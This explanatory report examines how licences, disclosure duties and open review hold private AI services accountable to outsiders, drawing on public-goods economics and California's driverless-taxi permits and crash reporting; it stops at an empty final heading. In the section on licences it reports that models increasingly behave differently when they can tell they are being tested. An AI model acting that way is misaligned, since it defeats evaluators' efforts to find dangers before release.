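# Public accountability for private AI services that affect other people's safety

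## Private AI services that affect the safety of outsiders

A safety-relevant AI service is an AI system, or a service that relies on one, that raises or lowers the risk of serious harm to people. Private companies run many such services, which often affect the safety of people who neither provide nor buy them. Economists call these people third parties, but writers on AI tend to use that term for auditors, so this report calls them outsiders.

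Outsiders cannot protect themselves by choosing another provider, but they may be able to rely on public accountability conditions. These are requirements on a provider that let the public, or someone acting for it, check the service and respond when it fails. The main ones are licences, duties to disclose information, and open review.

### Two kinds of service

Some private AI services can harm people who don't use them. A driverless taxi, for example, can endanger children on the street who never agreed to the risk. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into 2,895 taxis operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and most of the incidents came after the company said it had finished installing a software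 fix, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

Customers can also use general-purpose AI models, which write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, against people who have no account with the provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

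Other services exist to protect people. AI software can search a program for security flaws so that maintainers can fix them before an intruder finds them. In a safety evaluation, specialists test a model for dangerous abilities or conduct, ideally before its release. Failures of these services are harder to notice. If a flaw stays in the code, an evaluator misses a danger, or nobody buys the service, outsiders go without a protection they may never have heard of. Some systems belong to both kinds, since software that finds flaws is as useful to an intruder as to a defender.

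### Why customers and prices leave outsiders exposed

Customers' choices protect outsiders a little. A passenger who avoids cars that crash also spares the people those cars would have hit. But a taxi that drives past a stopped school bus puts its passenger in almost no danger and may even save a minute, so few passengers will change companies over it. When customers want to misuse a model, their choices make outsiders less safe, because a fraudster will look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

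The problem is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on outsiders and is missing from the price. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the usual example of a factory whose smoke makes life worse for the owner of a nearby house. The factory pays for its fuel and workers but not for the smoke, so it produces more than it would if it bore the whole cost.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety test. Suppose another month of testing would cost an AI company $10 million and avert $50 million of expected harm, of which the company would have borne only $5 million, through lawsuits and lost business. Society would gain a net $40 million from the test, but the company would lose $5 million by running it. A company that considered only its profits would release the model without the extra month of testing.

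Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the fullest treatment of AI companies' incentives to protect outsiders in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, some of them nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on people other than the user. For example, when a system makes intimate images of people without their consent, the victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product.

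Competition can tempt companies to test less before a release, because a company that delays may lose market share to a less cautious rival. Governments that regard AI as a strategic asset face a similar temptation. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well these work over the long term.

Courts could in principle make companies pay for the harm their AI services cause, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent harm. Victims can sue under existing law, but Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why that law may be inadequate. First, a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, in part because companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. Second, responsibility is spread among the developer of the model, the firm that built an application on it,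 the firm that deployed the application, and the user.

Private bargaining is another possible remedy. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who suffer from an externality can sometimes strike a deal with whoever causes it. A landlord might pay a factory to cut its smoke, for example. Helbling points out that such deals need clear property rights, low negotiation costs and no serious gap between what the two sides know. Parents along a taxi route cannot easily organise, and they cannot inspect the taxis' software. Future victims of a cyberattack cannot bargain because they do not yet know that they will be affected.

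The gap in knowledge is a separate problem, because it would remain even if customers cared a great deal about outsiders. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the result with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will not pay extra for the sound one. A company will likewise struggle to charge for precautions that nobody can observe.

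### Private sale, shared safety

The examples so far concern costs. Protective services raise the opposite difficulty, because their benefits spill over to people who have not paid.

Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the streetlight as an example of the second property, because a resident who pays for one cannot stop the neighbours from benefiting. A streetlight also has the first property, since the neighbours' use does not dim it. Whether a good is public has little to do with who supplies it, so a streetlight that a private household buys is as much a public good as one that the council installs.

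A privately sold service can also make people who don't buy it safer. This effect has been measured for Lojack, a small radio transmitter that an owner hides in a car and that the police switch on if the car is stolen. Because thieves cannot tell which cars carry one, the device makes stealing any car in the area riskier. Ayres and Levitt (1997), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated that buyers received less than ten per cent of the total benefit to society. In central cities, there was one fewer car theft a year for every three devices installed, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997). Some insurers gave discounts to owners who installed Lojack, but the discounts were far too small to raise the number of devices to the level that would have been best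 for everyone.

These estimates come from American cities in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the ten per cent figure can't be assumed to hold for AI, but the mechanism does carry over. If a company pays for an AI system to find a flaw in a widely used program, and the maintainers fix it, everyone who installs the new version is safer. The seller can refuse a customer access to the tool but has much less control over who benefits from the fix. Formal models of private provision predict that the market will supply too little of such a service.

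Some protection does not spread to others in this way. A visible deadbolt may just send the burglar next door, and NBER draws this contrast between precautions that thieves can see and those they cannot. An AI system that guards one company's network may work more like the deadbolt, leaving outsiders no safer and perhaps a little worse off. The effect on outsiders therefore depends on which kind of protection a service provides, which a label such as "AI security" does not show.

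### What each condition can do

A licence is official permission to operate that an authority can refuse, limit or withdraw. Of the main conditions, only a licence can keep a service from starting. Many safety rules do not require one. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car with no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal. Tesla itself had certified that the car met federal safety standards. That same day the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into the process and data behind the certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A licensing authority would have asked about both before the service began.

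A licence is only as reliable as the test behind it, however, and the tests for general-purpose models are weak. Bengio and colleagues report that current methods do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, and that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. The public also learns very little from a licence alone, because it shows that an authority was satisfied but not what the authority examined.

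A disclosure duty is an obligation to publish specified information or report it to an authority. It can reveal facts a company would rather keep quiet, such as an accident or a failed test, and it lets people compare companies. However, it cannot produce information the company never gathered, and it does not oblige anyone to act on what is disclosed. California, for instance, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents and penalises those who fail to, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that the state created no new liability for the harm itself. It proposes a severe remedy, under which a developer that keeps its methods closed would have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues on economic grounds that where the externality is large and outsiders know little, disclosure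 will not restore the incentive to take care unless liability rules accompany it.

Open review is examination by people outside the provider who publish their findings and the terms of their access. These reviewers, who may be auditors, evaluators or verifiers, can check a company's account of itself, and a disclosure duty alone provides no such check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites evidence that outside assessments have found safety and security problems that developers then fixed. It also argues that a company's own assessors work under pressure to release the product, and that independent auditors can offset this pressure.

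Open review has two limits. Reviewers can assess only what they have access to, and a clean result from a reviewer with little access or time is weak evidence of safety, so it is important to publish the terms of the review. Reviewers also seldom have the power to order changes or make a reluctant company take part. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the danger that only careful companies will volunteer, bearing the cost of review while the public remains exposed to careless ones.

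### Telling the public and telling a regulator

A public report reaches everyone, including outsiders, journalists, rival firms and attackers, so companies have some good reasons to leave things out. Details of an unrepaired flaw would help an intruder, and a full account of training methods would help a competitor. But a company can also use these reasons as an excuse to leave out something embarrassing, and a reader who sees only the edited report can't tell whether it has done so.

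A report to a regulator can include sensitive information. A regulator with the right powers can also ask follow-up questions and demand changes. But outsiders have to trust that the regulator reads the reports, understands them and acts on them, and they may never find out if it does nothing.

Public disclosure and government inspection can work together. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance*, a March 2024 report from a US government agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended that companies write separate disclosures for different audiences, at different levels of detail. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents and a registry of those audits that can be made public, and stated that independent audits do not remove the need for government inspection.

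### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

The name of a condition is a poor guide to its strength. A strict disclosure law may protect outsiders better than a lax licence. Readers can learn more from who sets the standard, who checks the service, who pays the checker, who sees the findings, and what happens after a failure. Who pays is easy to overlook, but a reviewer who hopes for another contract from the company under review has a reason to be lenient.

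The school-bus inquiry and Anthropic's account of misuse give very different answers.

| Question | Waymo and the school buses | Misuse of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | Traffic law, and NHTSA's judgement of what counts as a defect | Anthropic, which decides what it will treat as misuse |
| Who checks? | NHTSA; school districts also recorded violations | Anthropic's own threat intelligence team |
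| Who pays the checker? | Taxpayers | Anthropic |
| Who sees the findings? | NHTSA, and the public in part | The public sees the cases Anthropic selected; authorities and other companies receive information where Anthropic thinks it appropriate |
| What follows a failure? | A recall, then an inquiry into whether the recall worked | Anthropic disrupts the operation and strengthens its safeguards |

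Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical. Readers can learn a good deal from them about how attackers work, but not how common misuse is or how much of it the company missed. The Waymo inquiry's weakness is that it is slow. The regulator began looking into the school-bus violations in October 2025, and thirteen months later it was still investigating whether the cars would stop for school buses.

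## What economic theory predicts when private firms provide safety

Economists have a standard rule for how much of a public good a society should buy. Paul Samuelson set it out in a 1954 paper, but he traced the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

With an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer compares the price of one more loaf with what that loaf is worth to them alone. Many people can use the same unit of a public good at once, so its worth to society is the sum of its worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition is to keep buying until that sum, for the last unit, equals what the unit costs:

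MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first person, or what one more unit is worth to them, and MC is the marginal cost of producing that unit. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive the condition for Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. They should choose a bigger flat until the total they would give up for a little more room equals what that room costs.

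### Safety research that no company buys

Suppose that four AI companies could all use a new test for dangerous abilities once any one of them had paid $10 million to develop it. The test would save each company $3 million in failed launches and lawsuits and spare outsiders $20 million of harm. No company develops it, because each would spend $10 million to gain $3 million. Yet before subtracting the $10 million cost, the benefits would total $12 million for the four companies and $32 million for society as a whole.

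Further rounds of research usually bring less than the first. If each round is worth half as much as the one before, the figures (in millions of dollars) are these:

| Round | Cost | Gain to one company | Gain to all four | Gain to outsiders | Gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Second | 10 | 1.5 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Third | 10 | 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

A company acting alone would buy no research. The four companies acting together would buy one round but not a second, which would cost them $10 million and bring them $6 million in benefits. Under Samuelson's condition, which counts the benefits to everyone, the efficient amount is two rounds. An industry fund could therefore end free riding among the companies and still pay for only half the research worth doing.

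Even the industry fund is hard to set up, because only the company itself knows what the test is worth to it. If contributions depend on stated benefits, every company has a reason to understate them. If two of the four claimed a gain of $1 million instead of $3 million, the stated benefits would total $8 million, and the fund would reject a project that all four wanted. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's theory, explains that Samuelson thought such concealment defeated both markets and voluntary public finance, and that Samuelson had no workable alternative to offer.

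Critics immediately objected that few goods fit Samuelson's definition of a pure public good. Stephen Enke pointed out that highways, public hospitals and even police protection serve each person less well when others use them. Samuelson agreed, and described the pure public good as one extreme, with most real cases lying between it and a purely private good such as bread.

### How much of AI safety is a public good

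AI safety is a mixed case of this kind. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, distinguishes a world in which AI systems are safe and controllable from the means of achieving it. Everyone benefits from living in such a world, whoever paid for it. But computing power, research money and trained specialists are scarce, and whoever controls them can keep others from using them. Safety research findings fall in between, because a company can keep them secret for a time but they tend to spread.

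Blomquist and colleagues also raise objections to the public-good label. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may feel less pressure to deal with it. Companies that expect to give their safety research away may do less of it. Much of this research also makes models more capable, so a government may not want a rival to have it. Blomquist and colleagues think developers can share testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms without giving away much else. Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, is harder to separate from work on capabilities.

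The objection about responsibility matters most for public accountability conditions. A company that declines to fund shared research withholds a benefit, whereas a company whose taxi hits a child does harm. Both count the same in Samuelson's arithmetic, since both leave outsiders less safe than they could be. But governments tend to respond to a withheld benefit with subsidies or public funding, and to a harm with charges or rules. A disclosure duty can reveal that a piece of research is unfunded, but the research would still need funding from somewhere else.

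### When one careless company is enough

In Samuelson's theory, the supply of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that protection sometimes depends on the smallest contribution or the largest instead. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies this distinction to computer security and explains it with city walls. When builders all pile stone on one wall, its strength depends on their total effort. When the wall varies in height, the city's safety depends on the lowest stretch. When the city has several walls, its safety depends on the highest one.

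Using AI to search common software for flaws is close to the total-effort case, because each company's search adds to the number of flaws found. In Varian's model of this case, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free rides. Adding more beneficiaries increases the amount of work worth doing but not the amount done.

Securing dangerous models is a weakest-link problem. If several companies hold models that could help someone build a weapon, a thief needs to steal from only the least secure company. Blomquist and colleagues describe an international version, in which unsafe development in one country endangers the rest, as a disease outbreak does.

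Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be milder in weakest-link cases, where the least careful party determines everyone's safety. A company in such a case cannot rely on the others' efforts, because its own neglect would undo them. In Varian's model, identical parties can reach the ideal level of care without outside pressure, but they can also get stuck at a low level, since nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful party. When the parties differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all.

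That fairly reassuring result assumes that only the contributors are at risk. Suppose four companies could each spend $4 million on better security. If all four did, each would save $3 million and outsiders would save $20 million in total, so society would gain $32 million for the $16 million spent. But a company that acted alone would gain nothing, and an agreement binding all four would leave each $1 million worse off, so they would not sign one unless someone made them.

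For a best-shot case, Blomquist and colleagues suggest formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system will behave as specified. Once one team has a method that works, everyone can adopt it, and the runner-up's method adds little. Hirshleifer expected the shortfall to be worst here, because everyone can wait for someone else to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the three cases in experiments where participants moved in turn, and the results strongly confirmed the theory. (Varian's simpler model gives the same outcome for best shot as for total effort.)

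### Lighthouses and the case for private provision

Economists from John Stuart Mill onwards used the lighthouse as their example of a service that needs a government, because its keeper cannot make passing ships pay. In *The Lighthouse in Economics*, Coase (1974) looked at how England and Wales had actually lit their coasts.

England's chief lighthouse authority, Trinity House, had grown out of a medieval seamen's guild. Between 1610 and 1675 it built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten. A promoter would gather a petition from shipowners who said they would pay, then obtain a patent from the Crown to build the light and charge for it. Agents at the ports, commonly customs officials, collected a toll based on the size of the ship and the lights it had passed. By Coase's count, as quoted in Philanthropy Daily, private individuals had built 34 of the 46 lighthouses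 standing in 1820.

Historians have disagreed ever since about how private this system was. *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision* (Dunn, Bogart and colleagues, 2021) reviews the argument. Van Zandt replied to Coase in 1993 that the system was mixed, because the owners could earn a living only because the state enforced their tolls and protected their property rights. Bertrand and Taylor criticised the private owners' service, and Bertrand also blamed the arrangement for high costs and corruption.

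Dunn and colleagues added figures for 1831, when private lights had higher collection costs than Trinity House's lights and charged ships more, even after allowing for location and the type of light. Part of the reason was scale, since one agent could collect for many lights with about as much effort as for one. Scrutiny seems to have played a part too, as Trinity House had lowered its charges after a government inquiry in 1822. Dunn and colleagues think this helped it become the near-monopolist when an 1836 law forced several private owners to sell to it.

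Candela and Geloso defend a more fully private example in *The lightship in economics* (2018). A private lightship (an anchored vessel that carries a light) operated at a profit at the Nore, in the Thames estuary, without the government's help in collecting payment. They argue that Trinity House, a public authority, crowded out such private efforts, and that the failure was therefore its own rather than the market's.

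The Nore lightship shows that a public good can be provided privately, but most private lights relied on the Crown for the right to collect tolls. Private builders supplied money and initiative when Trinity House would not. Their main advantage was that they could collect tolls at the ports where ships had to dock. An AI company that finds flaws in shared software has no comparable place to charge everyone who benefits from the repair.

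Samuelson thought charging ships for a lighthouse would be wasteful even where it was possible, because serving one more ship costs nothing and a toll might keep that ship away. Coase found this paradoxical. Samuelson had first argued that the government should provide lighthouses because firms could not charge for them, and then argued that firms should not charge even if they could.

The economist Harold Demsetz argued in *The Private Production of Public Goods* (1970) that competing private firms can supply a public good efficiently if they can exclude people who do not pay, with different customers paying different prices for it.

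In the research example, excluding non-payers makes the first round of research worthwhile for a company, but not the second. A company that could keep its new test from non-payers might sell it to the three others for nearly $3 million each. Together with its own gain, that comes to almost $12 million, which exceeds the $10 million cost, so the company does the first round. It still ignores the benefit to outsiders, who have no use for an AI test and will never buy one, so it does not do the second round, which is worth $16 million to society.

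### Cost cuts that no contract covers

A firm that does supply a service also decides how good to make it. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models a government that can either run a service itself or pay a private firm to do so. Its main example is prisons. A contract can fix the price and the basic service, but nobody can foresee everything that might come up over five years of running a prison. Some of what the government wants is therefore noncontractible quality, which a contract or rule cannot specify and enforce.

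The manager of the service can put effort into two kinds of innovation:

- Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves c(*e*) but also lowers quality by b(*e*), for example by replacing experienced guards with cheaper ones.
- Effort *i* goes into improving quality. It is worth β(*i*), after subtracting any extra running costs.

Neither innovation breaches the contract. Both sides can see what has happened to quality, but they cannot prove it to a court. Society would do best with the efforts that maximise c(*e*) − b(*e*) + β(*i*) − *e* − *i*, and these satisfy two conditions:

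c′(*e*) − b′(*e*) = 1  and  β′(*i*) = 1

The prime marks denote the effect of a little more effort, and the 1 on the right is the cost of that effort. The manager should keep cutting costs until the last dollar of effort saves exactly one dollar more than the damage it does to quality.

A private owner behaves differently. The owner controls the building and the staff, so can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the whole saving. An improvement earns nothing unless the government agrees to pay for it, and in the model the two sides split that gain equally. The owner's conditions are therefore:

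c′(*e*) = 1  and  ½β′(*i*) = 1

The owner's choice no longer depends on the damage term b′, so the owner cuts costs too far. The owner also makes too few improvements, because the owner receives only half their value. A government employee needs permission for either kind of change and so takes the damage into account, but keeps at most half of any gain. The employee therefore cuts costs too little and makes too few improvements. Employees whom the government can easily replace have even weaker incentives.

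To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that c(*e*) = 12√*e*, b(*e*) = *e* and β(*i*) = 8√*i*, in millions of dollars, and that the government employee is irreplaceable.

| Arrangement | Effort on cutting costs | Cost saved | Quality lost | Effort on quality | Quality gained | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 | 36 | 9 | 16 | 32 | 34 |
| Private owner | 36 | 72 | 36 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
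| Government employee | 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| Private owner who pays for half the quality lost | 16 | 48 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 28 |

The private owner saves twice as much as the ideal, so private ownership looks best on the accounts alone. But after subtracting the lost quality and the effort, the cost cutting gains society nothing. The ranking depends on the numbers chosen. If cutting costs did a tenth as much damage, the private owner would beat the employee by about 44 to 37. Hart and colleagues conclude that costs are always lower under private ownership and that quality may be higher or lower. Their case for public provision is strongest when cost cutting does a lot of damage and when improvements either matter little or come just as readily from employees.

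The in-house figures also assume an honest government that shares society's goals. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption and find that politicians who take bribes privatise too much, while those who reward supporters with public jobs privatise too little.

Governments do not buy most of the AI services that affect outsiders. But Hart and colleagues note that a regulation can be read as an incomplete contract, and their argument then applies quite well to these services. An AI company might shorten a test, or employ fewer people to look for misuse, without breaking any rule. Its incentive to improve may be weaker than in their model, because a regulator does not normally pay for better protection, and a company that receives none of an improvement's value has no financial reason to make it.

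Competition would solve the problem of firms cutting quality if buyers could judge quality for themselves. Hart and colleagues show that a firm would then lose a dollar of revenue for each dollar of quality it cut, and private supply would be ideal. Competition protects outsiders less well because they are not the buyers.

### What measurement can recover

The last row of the table adds a simple form of accountability to the model, in which a regulator can measure half of the lost quality and charges the owner for that half. The owner now cuts costs until c′(*e*) − ½b′(*e*) = 1, which lowers effort on cost cutting from 36 to 16 and raises society's net gain from 12 to 28. Perfect measurement would add only 2 more, because the partial charge already stops the most harmful cuts, which are barely profitable.

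Disclosure can help make such a charge possible in two ways. It can give a regulator information that only the company had, which matters a lot for AI, where the assumption that both sides can see quality often fails. It can also let the regulator prove something that both sides already knew. If the law defines an incident and requires companies to report each one, a regulator can fine a company for having too many, or for hiding them. Under some proposals, competing private verifiers licensed by the government would do much of the measuring.

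These figures overstate the benefit of measurement in one way, because they are based on the assumption that the company cannot choose which half of the damage will be visible. Hart and colleagues relate their model to work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for one objective can lead people to neglect others. If a rule counts hours of testing, for instance, the company might spend those hours on tests it expects to pass. It is much harder to write a rule that makes people search thoroughly for a danger they would prefer not to find.

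### Liability or rules in advance

Courts can make a company pay for damage afterwards, or a regulator can require precautions beforehand. The legal economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and identified four factors for choosing between them.

Liability is attractive when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know most. AI developers usually know more about their own models than regulators do, which is a serious argument against detailed technical rules. Disclosure weakens that argument by narrowing the gap in knowledge.

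Another factor is whether the company could pay for the harm. A company worth $2 billion has nothing more to lose once the damage passes $2 billion. The third factor is the chance that it will escape a lawsuit, which is substantial for AI because harm is hard to trace. Both factors favour regulation, and they compound each other. Suppose the $2 billion company runs a one per cent risk of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but the company would expect to pay at most $20 million. If its victims had only an even chance of proving their case, that would fall to $10 million. The company would refuse a $50 million precaution that removed the risk, although society would gain $150 million from it. Compulsory insurance could partly correct this if insurers priced the risk well.

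Shavell's last factor, administrative cost, favours liability. Courts have to act only when someone suffers harm, while a regulator must spend time on companies that would never have hurt anyone.

Some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation, so Shavell concluded that societies should often use both. For AI, liability looks adequate for frequent, modest and traceable harms that a company can pay for, but much weaker for a rare disaster.

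The form of liability also matters. When safety depends on total effort, Varian shows that the right incentive is to fine the party that can prevent failure most cheaply an amount equal to everyone else's losses. In weakest-link cases, strict liability, which makes a party pay however careful it was, does not in general produce the right effort. A negligence rule does, because a party pays only if it fell below a set standard of care, which gives everyone the same level to aim for. Published safety practices and outside reviews could help courts determine what counts as reasonable care, even where no regulator enforces them.

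### Safety in an AI supply chain

None of these theories was built for AI, where one company often trains a model and many others build products on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which a single provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The model lowers the firms' costs, but it also causes accidents, for example when it gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firm that deployed it then loses money or reputation, while the provider bears no direct loss.

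The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, and each firm then bargains with it over a fee. Next, the firms choose how much safety training to add, and then they compete for customers. More safety data make accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The provider's data help every firm, while a firm's own data help only that firm but suit its task better.

Tsoy finds that the firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins business from its rivals, so each tries to stay ahead. The provider may spend too little, because its work benefits every firm that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so when each bargains with the provider separately. They are in much the same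 position as the four companies that would not develop a test.

In the model, more competition can reduce safety. It encourages firms to outdo each other, but it also reduces the profits at stake, and the second effect can be larger. Having more firms as customers, however, gives the provider more reason to invest in safety, because the same training can benefit all of them.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms. A very strict standard may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy attributes that result to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining among firms. Fines also increase safety investment. In a simple version where doubling the safety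 data halves the accidents, quadrupling a firm's cost per accident doubles the amount of safety data it wants.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more data can reduce. The analysis also assumes that firms are alike, that AI does not let one of them drive out the rest, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. This last assumption removes the difficulty at the centre of Hart and colleagues' model. Firms in Tsoy's model also respond only to costs that they bear, so harm to outsiders affects their choices only if a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity turns it into a cost for the firm. The model gives some reason to expect that competing travel agencies will fix a chatbot that annoys their customers, but little reason to expect that anyone in the chain will pay enough to protect strangers.

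### Four predictions

Taken together, these theories make predictions that real arrangements can bear out or contradict.

1. Companies will spend more on preventing failures that hurt them or their customers than on preventing equally serious failures that hurt outsiders. A company that paid heavily to protect outsiders, with no sale, lawsuit or reputation at stake, would be evidence against this.

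2. When a condition covers something measurable, companies will improve on that measure, and any cost cutting will move to things the condition does not cover. If safety improved just as much on the unmeasured side, noncontractible quality would be a smaller problem than Hart and colleagues suggest.

3. Disclosure will change conduct mainly where someone can act on it, such as a regulator with power over a permit, a court or a customer with an alternative. Clear improvements after publication alone, with nobody in a position to impose a cost, would count against the prediction.

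4. Voluntary arrangements will do least where safety depends on the least careful company. They may still produce useful research or find many flaws, because those tasks do not need everyone to take part. If voluntary schemes also brought in the companies with the most to hide, this prediction would be wrong.

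## Driverless taxis in California: a permit tied to crash reporting

California licenses driverless taxis because of the danger they pose to other people on the road. A company needs permits from two state agencies before it can charge for a ride, and it must report crashes to the state and to NHTSA, the federal regulator. The system failed seriously in October 2023, when a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street and Cruise left the dragging out of its first accounts to regulators.

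### From test car to paid ride

The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for a deployment permit, which lets it serve the public. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require an ordinary car to cover 50,000 miles in each phase of testing, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

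The application must contain a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to use. The California DMV's rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, also require the company to submit its record of test miles, collisions, hard braking and stranded cars. The company must state the car's operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions it is built for, and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside them. It must also show that it could pay $5 million in damages, which partly addresses Shavell's worry about companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

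The DMV grants the permit if the testing convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the rules never define this phrase, so much depends on the department's judgement. The DMV may consult outside experts on the safety case. The company pays a fee of $3,275, which can hardly cover an expert review, so the public presumably pays for most of the checking.

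A permit has no expiry date, but it covers only the service described in the application. The company needs new approval to add an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For an ordinary car, each of these changes requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates private passenger carriers, then decides whether the company may carry passengers. It created its two deployment programmes in November 2020, as CPUC (2020) announced. Inside Global Tech (2022) compares them with the pilot programmes that came before. For cars without a safety driver, the two sets of permits fit together like this:

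| Permit | What it allows |
|---|---|
| DMV testing, with a driver | Test drives with a safety driver in the car |
| DMV testing, driverless | Test drives with nobody in the driver's seat |
| DMV deployment | Service to the public within the approved conditions |
| CPUC driverless pilot | Free rides, with no sharing between separate parties |
| CPUC driverless deployment | Paid rides, which separate parties may share |

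Applicants to either driverless programme must submit a plan for protecting passengers, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. People outside the car depend mainly on the DMV for protection, whose test of unreasonable risk covers anyone the car might hit.

For Waymo's 2026 expansion, the DMV first approved a larger area and a new vehicle. The commission then accepted the company's updated passenger plan on 14 August, in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The new territory included Sacramento and San Diego, according to CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego*.

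### What a company must report

NHTSA has required reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current version of the requirement, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. The order covers a crash if the driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended.

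A company must report a driverless car's crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. When a Waymo taxi struck a child near a California school in January 2026 (The American Bazaar, 2026), the five-day deadline applied however slight the injury. Crashes that only damage property go into a monthly report, generally if the damage exceeds $1,000. A company that fails to report fully and truthfully faces fines of up to $27,874 a day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

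NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The amendment also ended the requirement to file at least one report a month and spared companies from reporting a crash that another company had already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Dropping duplicates makes the data cleaner, but without the monthly reports an outsider cannot distinguish a company that had no crashes from one that did not report them.

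NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but companies may ask it to withhold the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), and the written account of what happened. These details would do a good deal to help an outsider understand why the car crashed.

Under California's older rules, a testing permit required a company to report every crash to the DMV, but a commercial deployment permit did not, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. A company therefore had to report less to the DMV once it began serving the public.

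The 2026 rules close the gap by requiring a company with a deployment permit to send the DMV its full federal crash reports, or to tell the DMV if it had no collisions. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements still apply in California. Every quarter, the company also reports its miles, its system failures and any times a car became stuck. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice to the company. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

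### What Cruise left out

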